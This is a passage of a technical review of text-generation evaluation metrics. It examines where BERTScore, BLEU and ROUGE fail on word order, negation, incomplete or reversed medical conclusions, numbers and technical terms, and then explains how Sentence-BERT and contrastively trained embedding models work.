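BERTScore does respond to word order, since a random shuffle removed most of its score. BLEU fell further because random swaps break nearly every n-gram. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that a rearrangement does not lower BLEU if the number of matching n-grams stays the same.

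With repetition, BERTScore fell to zero, while BLEU stayed at about 0.2 despite its clipping. This is surprising because BERTScore lets tokens share a match, which might be expected to favour a text that repeats a few key terms. The score may have fallen because each extra copy has different neighbours and so gets a different vector. The test used as many repetitions as the reference had tokens, so a text that uses "glucose" twice too often might lose very little.

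Negation barely changed either score. Adding "not" leaves nearly all the words in place, so any score that averages over matches will stay high. Koch and colleagues had no human ratings for judging how large each drop should have been. Their negation software was also experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes 18 tests of fluency and consistency, covering errors such as missing prepositions, negated sentences and irrelevant sentences. To pass, a score had to fall steadily as the damage increased, by any amount. BERTScore passed nearly all of the tests. Its most important failure was on news summaries cut off before the end. Removing more text raised its precision, which offset the loss of recall, so F1 didn't fall. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed this test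 too. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight, although recall failed to penalize candidates that simply copied the source text.

BLEU passed all of the translation tests, even though it agrees less well with human ratings than newer scores do. A score should at least fall when a text gets worse, but one that does can still be of little use for comparing good texts.

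### Damaged text against good text in other words

The question pairs with swapped words on which BERTScore beat BLEU come from PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. A typical false paraphrase turns "Flights from New York to Florida" into "Flights from Florida to New York". *BERTScore* also reports results for ordinary question pairs. Each figure is again the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one:

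| Score | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore with idf weighting | 0.777 | 0.693 |

On ordinary question pairs, BERTScore did only slightly better than the two n-gram scores. On PAWS, the n-gram scores dropped almost to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, while BERTScore fell by less than 0.08. This suggests that its advantage on PAWS comes from sensitivity to word order. A version of BERT trained on PAWS examples reached 0.831.

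Both kinds of PAWS pair share most of their words, so vocabulary gives neither much of an advantage. In practice, vocabulary often favors one candidate, as when a bad candidate copies the reference's wording and a good one doesn't. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested that situation with translations from German. Each example had two correct English translations and at least one bad one. One correct translation served as the reference, and the test was whether BERTScore ranked the other above the bad ones.

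In a collection of short sentences that each test a point of grammar or vocabulary, BERTScore gave the correct translation the highest score 75.5% of the time, and BLEU did so 36.2% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded about 38% of the time, because most examples had two bad translations. BERTScore did best where the error was a wrong content word. It was right in every example with an ambiguous word, but in only 43% of the examples testing function words. In one of the function-word examples, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?", and one of the bad ones was "You're crazy, or?"

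A second collection contained real machine translations, corrected versions of them, and independent human translations. When the human translation was the reference, BERTScore ranked the corrected version above the uncorrected one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. When the corrected version was the reference, BERTScore had to rank the human translation above the uncorrected machine translation, which shared most of the reference's wording. Its accuracy fell to between 44% and 50% for every type of error except untranslated words, where it was 73%. BLEU's accuracy was below 13% for every type. Both versions of the test used the same translations with the same errors, so the difference must come from how closely each candidate's wording matched the reference.

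Hanna and Bojar also scored essays by learners of English, leaving a chosen number of grammatical errors in each sentence. The average BERTScore fell from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five, which they count in BERTScore's favour. But the sentences with five errors came from a different, harder set, and even their fully corrected versions scored lower. The gap between a sentence with errors and its corrected version was 0.009 for one error, 0.019 for three and 0.009 for five. So errors did lower the score, but only slightly, and the drop didn't grow steadily with their number.

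Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated how far such scores follow shared vocabulary. They fitted this equation to pairs of sentences:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{sem} + \beta \cdot \text{syn} + \gamma \cdot \text{lex} + \delta \cdot \text{morph} + \epsilon$$

Here *sem* is a human rating of how close the two meanings are, *syn* is the similarity of their grammatical structure, *lex* is the share of single words in common regardless of order, and *morph* is a rough measure of similar word forms. Because they standardized all the quantities, the weights are comparable. These are the weights for meaning and shared words in two collections, one of translations and one of simpler English sentence pairs:

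| Score | Translations: meaning | Translations: shared words | Sentence pairs: meaning | Sentence pairs: shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SBERT | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

If two translations have the same rating for meaning and match on the other two factors, the one that shares more words with the reference tends to get a clearly higher BERTScore. SBERT, an early sentence encoder, depended less on shared words and was almost unaffected by grammatical structure, which had a weight of 0.16 for BERTScore on translations. The average of BERTScore and a multilingual relative of SBERT agreed 8% better with human ratings of individual translations than the better of the two alone.

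Kaster and colleagues also compared scores for paraphrases with scores for shuffled sentences. They took 1,452 news sentences that professional translators had paraphrased as freely as possible, and shuffled the nouns in each original. For "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California", the paraphrase had the 13-year-old "injured by a shark while diving for lobsters", and the shuffled version changed "on lobster dive" to "on dive lobster". On average, the paraphrases shared about half of their words with the originals, and the shuffled versions shared almost all. The scores they tested, including BERTScore, were clearly higher for the shuffled versions. On 100 examples from PAWS, where the paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original, the scores were slightly higher for the paraphrases on average.

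These results are consistent because bad word order lowers BERTScore, but different vocabulary usually lowers it more. BERTScore can do fairly well on PAWS and still rank a scramble above a free paraphrase. A good score would not rank the shuffled sentence first, even though some of the shuffles are mild and a reader could still guess what "dive lobster" means.

Good human writing can also score lower than model output. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) used photographs with five human captions each and scored every caption against the other four. The human captions had an average BERTScore of 0.55, whereas captions from a trained model scored 0.61 against the same references. The human captions probably scored lower because people describe the same picture in different words, while a model tends to use the usual ones.

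### Fluent text that doesn't hang together

A passage can be incoherent even when each sentence is well written, like the bridge summary that never links the crack to the closure. Tests that shuffle words or swap nouns don't check for this, because those changes usually damage the sentences themselves.

He and colleagues ran the closest test of overlap scores, swapping random pairs of whole sentences in news summaries of about three sentences and translated talks of about seven. BERTScore and ROUGE both fell as the order got worse. The researchers presumably ran ROUGE-L on each text as one long sequence, since Lin's version for several sentences would not have changed. Only two measures failed the test, one of which was MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts.

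But any steady fall in score, however small, was enough to pass. A passage with its sentences out of order keeps nearly all of the reference's words and most of its phrases, so it could lose a few points and still score far higher than a coherent passage that uses different words. The test also covers only incoherence caused by sentence order. A generated text can have its sentences in a sensible order but give reasons that don't support its conclusion, and reordering the sentences wouldn't fix that.

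*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, a September 2026 study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, has a better design. A language model rewrote 500 passages so that causes and effects were swapped, sentences contradicted one another, transitions broke down or the topic drifted. Simple programs added mechanical damage, such as shuffled sentences, for a total of nine kinds of damage. The model also paraphrased the same passages without changing their claims or logic. A measure counts as detecting the damage only if it responds more strongly to the damaged passages than to the most heavily reworded paraphrases.

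Liu and colleagues tested measures that compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, so their results don't include BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore. The nearest relative is Fréchet-BERT Distance, which also uses vectors from BERT. Its response is in units of the ordinary variation between samples of human text:

| Change to the passages | Response of Fréchet-BERT Distance |
|---|---|
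| Harmless paraphrase | 0.2 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.2 |
| Contradictions added | 0.2 |
| Topic drift | 0.5 |
| Broken transitions | 0.8 |
| Sentences reordered | 1.0 |
| Words shuffled | 9.7 |
| Sentences repeated | 60.7 |

Token overlap responded strongly to broken wording but did not distinguish reversed causes or contradictions from harmless rewording. A measure based on MiniLM sentence embeddings also missed these two. The paper's own measure, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model with a prompt about the coherence and order of ideas, separated all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase.

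BERTScore would probably also miss much of this damage, because a contradiction or a reversed cause can leave most words with a close match in the reference. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from Fréchet-BERT Distance, which doesn't compare each text with its own reference as BERTScore does. Nobody appears to have tested BERTScore or ROUGE on fluent but disconnected passages with paraphrases as a control.

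### Technical terms

Everything so far applies equally to text without jargon. A scrambled version of "people like foreign cars" gains as much from shared words as a scrambled sentence about metformin. The claim about technical terms is more specific and needs evidence that these terms raise a score more than other words do.

The captioning study comes close to testing this. Caglayan and colleagues treated one set of human captions for 5,000 photographs as the output of a model and scored it against the other four sets. They then replaced chosen words with a placeholder and scored it again. They rescaled BERTScore but otherwise kept its default settings, with idf weighting off. The undamaged captions scored 0.551. Dividing each fall by the share of words replaced gives a rough price per word:

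| Words replaced | Share of all words | Fall in BERTScore | Fall per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (fewer than 30 uses in the training captions) | 1.44% | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| "people" | 0.61% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| "man" | 1.21% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Random content words | 16.7% | 0.138 | 0.008 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 0.071 | 0.004 |

Losing every rare word lowered the score by only 0.008, a difference that a developer could easily overlook. Replacing "woman" with "man" throughout lowered it by 0.002. Per word, rare words mattered somewhat more than "a" but no more than common nouns. This complicates the charge about jargon, because with idf weighting off, a model gains little from difficult terms, whether it gets them right or merely drops them into a text.

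Plain wording alone can also get a fairly high score. Caglayan and colleagues gave each of 3,000 videos the same caption, "A man is working out in front of a group of people", which contains no technical terms. Its BERTScore was 0.500, compared with 0.605 for a trained model that had processed the videos.

The captions don't prove that jargon has no special effect. People describing the same photograph seldom choose the same rare word, so many of the replaced words probably had no exact match to begin with. The BLEU results are consistent with this, as replacing 1% of the words lowered the score by about 0.11 points if they were rare, but by 0.38 if they were random content words. Specialists, however, tend to use the same terms. Technical terms also make up much more than 1.44% of a typical medical abstract, so their combined effect could be large even if each one counts no more than an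 ordinary noun.

Rare words might also have an advantage that doesn't depend on idf, because their vectors stay closer together from one context to the next. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared about 5,400 pairs of sentences that use the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes not. The cosine between the word's two BERT vectors was lower for more frequent words, even among pairs with the same sense. In the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while a cutoff on the cosine classified only 25% as having the same meaning.

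If the same holds in BERTScore, "hepatic" in the candidate would match "hepatic" in the reference more closely than "lowers" matches "lowers", and a list of shared terms like this would get a higher average than a list of shared everyday verbs. But Zhou and colleagues used vectors from the last four layers of a smaller BERT model and didn't compute BERTScore. Word frequency explained only about 13% of the variation in their cosines, so the effect on a whole text could be too small to matter.

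*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for lay readers. N-gram scores generally correlated poorly with human ratings of both simplicity and accuracy, even with four human-written references for each sentence. The organizers explain that a sentence can be rewritten well in more ways than four references can cover. Under this explanation, the scores penalize rewording but don't need to reward jargon to produce the poor correlation.

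In *APPLS*, Guo, August and colleagues built a test set for plain-language summaries with one group of changes for simplification and another for coherence. Separating the two is right, but plain-language writing adds background explanations as well as removing jargon, so a change in score after simplification may not be due to vocabulary.

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of jargon while keeping coherence fixed. Such an experiment could take a coherent passage and an incoherent one, write each with and without technical terms, and score all four versions against both a technical reference and a plain one. The plain reference is essential because if technical terms raise the score only when the reference also contains them, the increase comes from matching words, as it would with any shared word. The experiment would also need to replace an equal number of ordinary words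 with synonyms and run BERTScore with and without idf weighting. Until someone does this, the claim that technical terms in particular raise overlap scores is an inference from how the scores work.

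## BERTScore on specialist and long documents

Summaries of the same drug trial use many of the same terms, whatever result they report, so BERTScore has little with which to tell a good machine-written summary from a bad one. The two may differ only in a "not", a digit or a missing section. In a 60-token conclusion, a single token whose best-match similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers recall by only 0.0025.

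Most of the known failures on specialist text concern missing content or false claims, not coherence:

| Text | What goes wrong | Quality at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Policy briefs | BERTScore stays high when whole sections are missing | Completeness |
| Conclusions of medical reviews | BERTScore stays the same when the findings are reversed | Factual accuracy |
| Financial sentences | BERTScore barely changes when a figure is badly wrong | Factual accuracy |
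| Answers about plants | BERTScore is low for correct answers with more or less detail than the reference | None, since the answers are good |

### Missing sections and extra details

A policy brief is a short article that explains a scientific paper to policymakers. For *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 briefs from journals such as *Nature Energy*, each written by the researchers whose paper it explains, and used them as references for machine-written briefs. A full brief has a title and sections on the policy problem, the findings, the study and the policy implications. BERTScore remained high even when key sections were missing, which Wu and colleagues attributed to overlapping words. ROUGE dropped sharply after paraphrasing or minor grammatical changes that preserved the meaning.

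An incomplete brief can keep a high BERTScore, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candidate copies only the first half of the reference. Its tokens match their originals at 0.98, slightly below 1 because the surrounding text has changed. The reference tokens in the missing half still have matches averaging 0.86, because both halves are about the same subject. Recall is then 0.92, precision is 0.98 and F1 is 0.95. A complete brief in different words, with matches averaging 0.90 in both directions, gets an F1 of 0.90. High precision partly offsets the effect of the missing text on F1, as it did when He and colleagues cut news summaries short, but here the incomplete brief also has higher recall than the complete one.

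Long documents are also a problem because RoBERTa-large, the recommended model for English, accepts at most 512 tokens, which is usually fewer than 400 words. The standard software discards the rest, so an error on the third page of a candidate has no effect on the score unless the evaluator splits the documents and scores them in parts.

Wu and colleagues also say that neither BERTScore nor ROUGE captures reasoning, structure or the link between claims and evidence. This criticism is about coherence, which deleting sections and rewording sentences don't test. Their replacement, an LLM judge with separate instructions for each section, is more informative about where coherence matters. The judge grades both structure and content for the policy problem, because the sentences in that section form a causal chain. It grades only content for the findings, methods and implications, because Wu and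 colleagues regard these as mostly independent points. Some sections of a long document may therefore depend much more on coherence than others.

*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of the reverse error, a low score for a complete answer. The study tested a French-language system that answers questions about plant descriptions, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of its answers. Asked for the color of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, the system answered that the underside "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs". The reference was "The hairs are white." The expert gave the answer full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, but its BERTScore was 0.80. Another answer listed the organs mentioned in a description but left out the peduncle, or flower stalk. The expert took off a mark for completeness, but the BERTScore was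 0.96.

In this pair, BERTScore rated the incomplete answer well above the complete one. The main reason is probably that the list closely followed the reference's wording, while the answer about hairs added details the reference lacked. Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with serious errors can also score well, but the three examples they print all got full marks for accuracy, so they are better evidence that BERTScore underrates good answers.

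### Opposite findings and wrong figures

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies on one question, such as whether a treatment works. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave language models the titles of 81 published meta-analyses and the abstracts of the studies behind each one, and asked them to write each meta-analysis's conclusion. The reference was the published conclusion.

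In a second condition, Ha and colleagues reversed the evidence. They had a language model rewrite the abstracts with opposite findings, while keeping the study design, the medical terminology and a plausible tone. The models accepted the false abstracts and wrote coherent conclusions from them. Three LLM judges compared every conclusion with the published one on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, reversed evidence | Judges, correct evidence | Judges, reversed evidence |
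|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

Two other versions of Qwen3 8B gave similar results. In all, five of the seven models had a slightly higher BERTScore with reversed evidence. The standard errors are about 0.01, so these differences may be due to chance. But reversing the findings of a medical review should lower a score by far more than that.

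The result goes further than Koch and colleagues' test, in which negating sentences in an otherwise identical copy of the original text barely lowered BERTScore. In this case the models wrote new conclusions in their own words, and BERTScore still couldn't separate true conclusions from false ones.

The judges had an easier task in one respect, because their instructions reserved a score of 0 for conclusions that contradict the reference. Human raters with medical backgrounds also scored some of the conclusions, and their ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.65 to 0.81. That check covered only 20 meta-analyses and didn't include the reversed evidence.

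Ha and colleagues also had the models write conclusions from memory, without the abstracts, and BERTScore didn't reflect the drop in quality for Gemma 27B. Human raters scored its conclusions about one point higher on the five-point scale when it had the abstracts, but BERTScore was 0.840 with them and 0.845 without. The raters saw only a sample of the 81 conclusions, so the two comparisons don't cover exactly the same texts, but a one-point gap is large when the best model averages just over 3.

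Numbers are a narrower version of the same problem, since BERTScore readily matches "4" with "40". Huang and colleagues changed one number at a time, at random or by fixed rules, in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. With BERT-base, the results were:

| Test | Random changes | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the closest value scores above the farthest | 92% | 83% |
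| Agreement between the scores' order and the true order (tau-b) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Share of correct comparisons between changes in two different sentences | 67% | 48% |

Further training on financial documents didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with FinBERT, a version of BERT trained this way, and none of the percentages changed by much more than one point.

The 48% in the last row is probably not as bad for BERTScore as it looks, because Huang and colleagues measure the size of a change by subtracting one number from the other. By that measure, going from 1,000 to 1,010 is a bigger change than going from 2 to 9, though most readers of a financial report would say the opposite. The tests within a single sentence are fairer, and there BERTScore responds to the size of a number, but not reliably enough to check figures. An evaluator who cares about figures can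 extract them from both texts and compare them directly.

### Does BERTScore reward the right terminology?

If BERTScore mostly rewarded good technical vocabulary, it should agree with an expert's ratings of terminology. In the botanical study it didn't. These are the Pearson correlations across the 100 answers:

| Expert's rating | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.29 |
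| Completeness | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Fluency | 0.20 or less | 0.20 or less |
| Terminology | 0.11 or less | 0.11 or less |

BERTScore did somewhat better than ROUGE-L on the first three qualities, though neither agreed closely with the expert. Nainia and colleagues take the last row as a sign that automatic scores can't measure the correct use of specialist language.

Their data can't establish this, though it may be true. The average terminology rating was 4.78 out of 5, so there were few mistakes for any score to detect. The system also answered from a description that already contained the right terms. A correlation is bound to be weak when almost every answer gets the same rating, and with only one expert, nobody can tell how much of the remaining variation is noise. The ratings also measure whether the terms are correct, not how many there are. An answer could needlessly repeat a dozen botanical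 terms and still use each one correctly.

The study doesn't test coherence either. Most of the questions have short factual answers, and Nainia and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may raise coherence problems they didn't examine.

Technical vocabulary might cause a different problem if the model behind BERTScore doesn't know the words. Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, investigated this with translations into English from seven languages. They changed the spelling of words in the references, for example by replacing letters with symbols that look similar, and checked how well BERTScore still agreed with human ratings. At the heaviest setting, each letter had a 30% chance of being replaced. These are the average correlations for lookalike symbols, on a measure similar to Kendall's tau:

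| Model and layer | Normal spelling | Heavy changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, usual layer | 0.318 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base, first layer | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| ByT5-small, first layer | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| ByT5-large, usual layer | 0.319 | 0.036 |
| ByT5-large, first layer | 0.285 | 0.262 |

With BERT-base at its usual layer, agreement with people almost disappeared. ByT5-large, which reads text byte by byte instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, did just as badly at its usual layer. Taking the vectors from the first layer improved agreement for both kinds of model. Vu and colleagues suggest that errors build up as a text passes through more layers. If so, the layer that works best on ordinary translations, which BERTScore's designers chose, may be a poor choice for unusual text.

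Vu and colleagues count a word as unknown if BERT has to split it into pieces, which includes many drug names. But a drug name is much easier to handle than a misspelled word. A language model may have been trained on thousands of uses of "metformin" and learned what its pieces mean together, but it has probably never seen a word with a third of its letters replaced by odd symbols. The experiment also changed only the references, so the altered words no longer matched the candidates, whereas in specialist writing the reference and candidate usually spell a term identically.

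Real unfamiliar words seem to affect BERTScore less. Vu and colleagues also tested translations between Hindi and Bengali and between Xhosa and Zulu, where passages averaged 19 to 29 unknown tokens. Switching from multilingual BERT to ByT5-small raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.02 to 0.05. For Zulu into Xhosa, multilingual BERT still reached a correlation of 0.488. So BERTScore doesn't necessarily fail on unfamiliar vocabulary, but an evaluator in a field with rare symbols, codes or chemical formulas has reason to test it on such text before using it.

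### Small gaps between scores

BERTScore can rank systems sensibly even when its values hardly differ. The clearest example comes from children's stories rather than specialist text. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 32 AI systems that continue a picture book with an illustration, narration and speech. They scored the narration on 900 pages with BERTScore and with three LLM judges, which rated the narration's continuity with the previous page, its match with the reference and two other qualities.

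With BERTScore multiplied by ten, the systems' averages ran from 8.02 to 9.08. The judges' averages ran from 3.30 to 9.39. Some of this contrast is only a matter of scale, which rescaling would reduce. But systems with the same BERTScore could also be far apart in the judges' ratings:

| System's text model | BERTScore | Judges' average | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.882 | 9.37 | 245 |
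| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.872 | 7.02 | 240 |
| Omni-Diffusion | 0.872 | 4.12 | 129 |
| Dynin-Omni | 0.908 | 6.23 | 143 |
| AnyGPT | 0.802 | 3.30 | 381 |

Even so, the two measures tended to give higher scores to the same systems. Their Pearson correlation was 0.538, and their Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of ranks instead of scores, was 0.704.

Two unusual systems strongly affect the Pearson correlation. AnyGPT is last on both measures, which raises it. Dynin-Omni has the highest BERTScore but only a middling rating from the judges, which lowers it. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation is about 0.39 without AnyGPT. Without either system it is about 0.79, which suggests better agreement than the headline figure does. However, the 32 systems use only 13 different text models, so they provide fewer than 32 independent comparisons.

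BERTScore may have reflected a real fault of style, wordiness, that the judges' ratings did not. The reference narration averages 107 characters, and the largest models wrote more than twice as much, which Hyeon and colleagues consider too wordy for a children's book. Longer narration tended to have a lower BERTScore but slightly higher ratings from the judges. However, the judges ranked the systems' narration much as human raters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86.

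Small gaps in BERTScore are harder to distinguish from chance variation when there are few texts. In the medical study, a standard error of 0.011 over 81 conclusions implies that individual BERTScores had a standard deviation of about 0.1. With that much variation, a developer would need about 800 texts from each of two models for a gap of 0.01 between their mean scores to be twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same inputs can reduce that number, because a difficult input tends to lower both scores.

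## How sentence-embedding similarity is computed

Sentence-embedding similarity compares two vectors, one for each text, whereas BERTScore compares every token in one text with every token in the other. By 2019, a common way to get a text's vector was to run the text through BERT and average the token vectors, but this gave poor results.

### Why averaged BERT vectors worked badly

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested the practice on seven collections of sentence pairs with human ratings of how close the two meanings were. They took the cosine for each pair and computed its Spearman correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100:

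| Vector for each sentence | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT, vector of the opening marker | 29.19 |
| BERT, average of all token vectors | 54.81 |
| GloVe, average of all word vectors | 61.32 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.89 |

BERT adds a special token, the opening marker, to the start of every text. GloVe is an older method that, like Word2Vec, gives each word the same vector in every context. Averaged GloVe vectors did better than averaged BERT vectors, even though BERT takes context into account.

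BERT's vectors did contain useful information. On seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, a simple classifier was right 84.94% of the time using averaged BERT vectors and 81.52% using GloVe vectors. Reimers and Gurevych explain that a classifier learns how much weight to give each entry of a vector, while cosine similarity treats all entries alike. The later discovery of rogue dimensions fits this explanation.

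### What Sentence-BERT changed

The usual way to compare two sentences with BERT was to feed in both at once and train the model to output a similarity rating, a design called a *cross-encoder*. Cross-encoders are accurate but slow for search. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and then compares the resulting embeddings by cosine similarity.

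Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT by running the two sentences of a pair through two copies of BERT with identical weights. They averaged each sentence's token vectors to get the sentence embeddings $u$ and $v$. A small classifier then used $u$, $v$ and the entry-by-entry difference $|u-v|$ to predict whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They trained on about a million sentence pairs with these labels, adjusting both the classifier and BERT to correct wrong predictions. Training took less than 20 minutes. Afterwards they discarded the classifier and compared embeddings by cosine similarity.

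Removing the difference $|u-v|$ lowered the correlation with human ratings on a development set from 80.78 to 66.04. The pooling method mattered much less with this kind of training. Averaging scored 80.78, using the opening marker 79.80, and taking the largest value of each entry 79.07. When the model was trained directly on similarity ratings instead, taking the largest value scored only 69.92, while averaging, which is still the usual choice, scored 87.44.

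The speed of sentence embeddings matters less in evaluation than in search, because an evaluator compares each candidate with one reference, so a cross-encoder needs only one run per pair. A cross-encoder can also be more accurate. After training on both the labelled pairs and the similarity ratings, the base-size cross-encoder reached a correlation of 88.33 on a standard test set, compared with 85.35 for Sentence-BERT. The two scored about the same when trained on the ratings alone.

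The gap was wider on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Raters counted two arguments as similar only if both made similar claims for similar reasons, which is closer to what an evaluator of long texts wants to know. When Reimers and Gurevych trained on two of the topics and tested on the third, the base-size cross-encoder scored 57.23 and Sentence-BERT scored 50.65. They suggest that the cross-encoder could compare the two arguments word by word, whereas Sentence-BERT had to map each argument to a vector separately. The difference almost disappeared when the training data included all three topics (74.84 against 74.13).

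### The contrastive loss

Most encoders that evaluators use today come from a later project, described in *Train a Sentence Embedding Model with 1 Billion Training Pairs* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The project kept the paired encoders and the pooling but replaced the three-way classifier with *contrastive* training, in which the encoder learns to pick a text's true partner from a group of candidates.

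Training uses batches of $n$ matching pairs. In pair $i$, the first text is $a_i$ (the *anchor*) and its partner is $p_i$. A question might be the anchor and its answer the partner. The quantity that training reduces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp\big(C\cos(a_i, p_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(C\cos(a_i, p_j)\big)}$$

where each cosine compares the embeddings of two texts. (Hugging Face's printed formula omits the logarithm, though the accompanying text correctly calls the loss cross-entropy.)

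The numerator depends on the cosine between an anchor and its own partner. The denominator sums the same expression over every partner in the batch. The fraction is therefore between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability of choosing the right partner. The negative logarithm turns a fraction of 1 into a loss of 0 and a small fraction into a large loss, and the rest of the formula averages over the batch. Training lowers the loss by moving the embeddings of partners closer together and those of mismatched texts apart.

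The scale $C$, usually 20, spreads the cosines out. Suppose a batch has 1,024 pairs, the true partner has a cosine of 1, and all the others have a cosine of 0. With $C = 1$, the true partner's share would be only about 0.3%, so even a perfect encoder would have a large loss. With $C = 20$, the share is almost 100%. Some papers instead give the *temperature*, $1/C$, which is 0.05 for a scale of 20. The *Losses* page in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the software library that grew out of Sentence-BERT, calls the loss MultipleNegativesRankingLoss and lists InfoNCE and "in-batch negatives loss" among its other names.

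What the encoder learns depends on the alternatives in the batch. Take the question "How many people live in Berlin?" and three possible partners, with invented cosines:

| Possible partner | Cosine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Around 3.5 million people live in Berlin" (the true one) | 0.70 | 73.1% |
| "Around 1.9 million people live in Hamburg" | 0.65 | 26.9% |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.30 | 0.02% |

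The loss for this question is 0.31, nearly all of it from the Hamburg sentence. Without that sentence, the true answer's share would be 99.97% and the encoder would learn almost nothing from the example. Alternatives that are hard to tell from the true partner are called *hard negatives*. The project tried to get more of them by using large batches and drawing many of a batch's pairs from the same dataset, where texts are more likely to share a subject.

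The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the cosines. If every cosine in the table rose by 0.1, the fraction's numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor, so the loss would stay the same. Training sets how far the right partner's cosine should be above the wrong ones, but it doesn't give a value such as 0.8 any particular meaning.

### What counts as a matching pair

Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the model card (the description published with a model) for one of these encoders, lists 1.17 billion training pairs. Grouped by type, they are:

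| Type of pair | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 726 | 62% |
| Scientific papers (titles, abstracts and citations) | 211 | 18% |
| Duplicate questions from WikiAnswers | 77 | 7% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 69 | 6% |
| Questions with generated answers (PAQ) | 64 | 6% |
| Sentences with labels for implication or contradiction | 0.28 | 0.02% |

The remaining 2% or so comes from search queries, image captions and other small collections. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 1,024 pairs each, so it used at most 102 million pairs, less than 9% of the total. The project sampled some collections more heavily than others, so the shares used in training may differ from these.

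Few of these paired texts mean the same thing. A reply on Reddit may disagree with the comment before it, and a paper may cite another to dispute its results. A high cosine therefore indicates that two texts plausibly belong together, but they may not make the same claim. Sentence-BERT's original training emphasized contradiction much more, because it was one of the three labels the classifier had to predict.

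The training gives little reason to expect that negative cosines imply semantically opposite texts, although *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) states that they do. Training pushes apart the embeddings of mismatched texts, which are mostly about different subjects, whereas two opposite claims about metformin share a subject and most of their words.

### MPNet, RoBERTa and MiniLM encoders

The project applied this training to about 20 existing language models. The names of the resulting encoders begin with "all-" and usually include the name of the underlying model:

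| Encoder | Layers | Numbers in each vector | Stated input limit, in tokens | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 12 | 768 | 384 | 1.17 billion |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 24 | 1,024 | 128 | Over 1 billion |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6 | 768 | 128 | Over 1 billion |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 6 | 384 | 256 | 1.17 billion |

The RoBERTa limits and vector lengths come from PromptLayer's model-card summaries, *all roberta large v1* and *all distilroberta v1*. The model all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger relative of the last encoder, has 12 layers and also produces vectors of 384 numbers.

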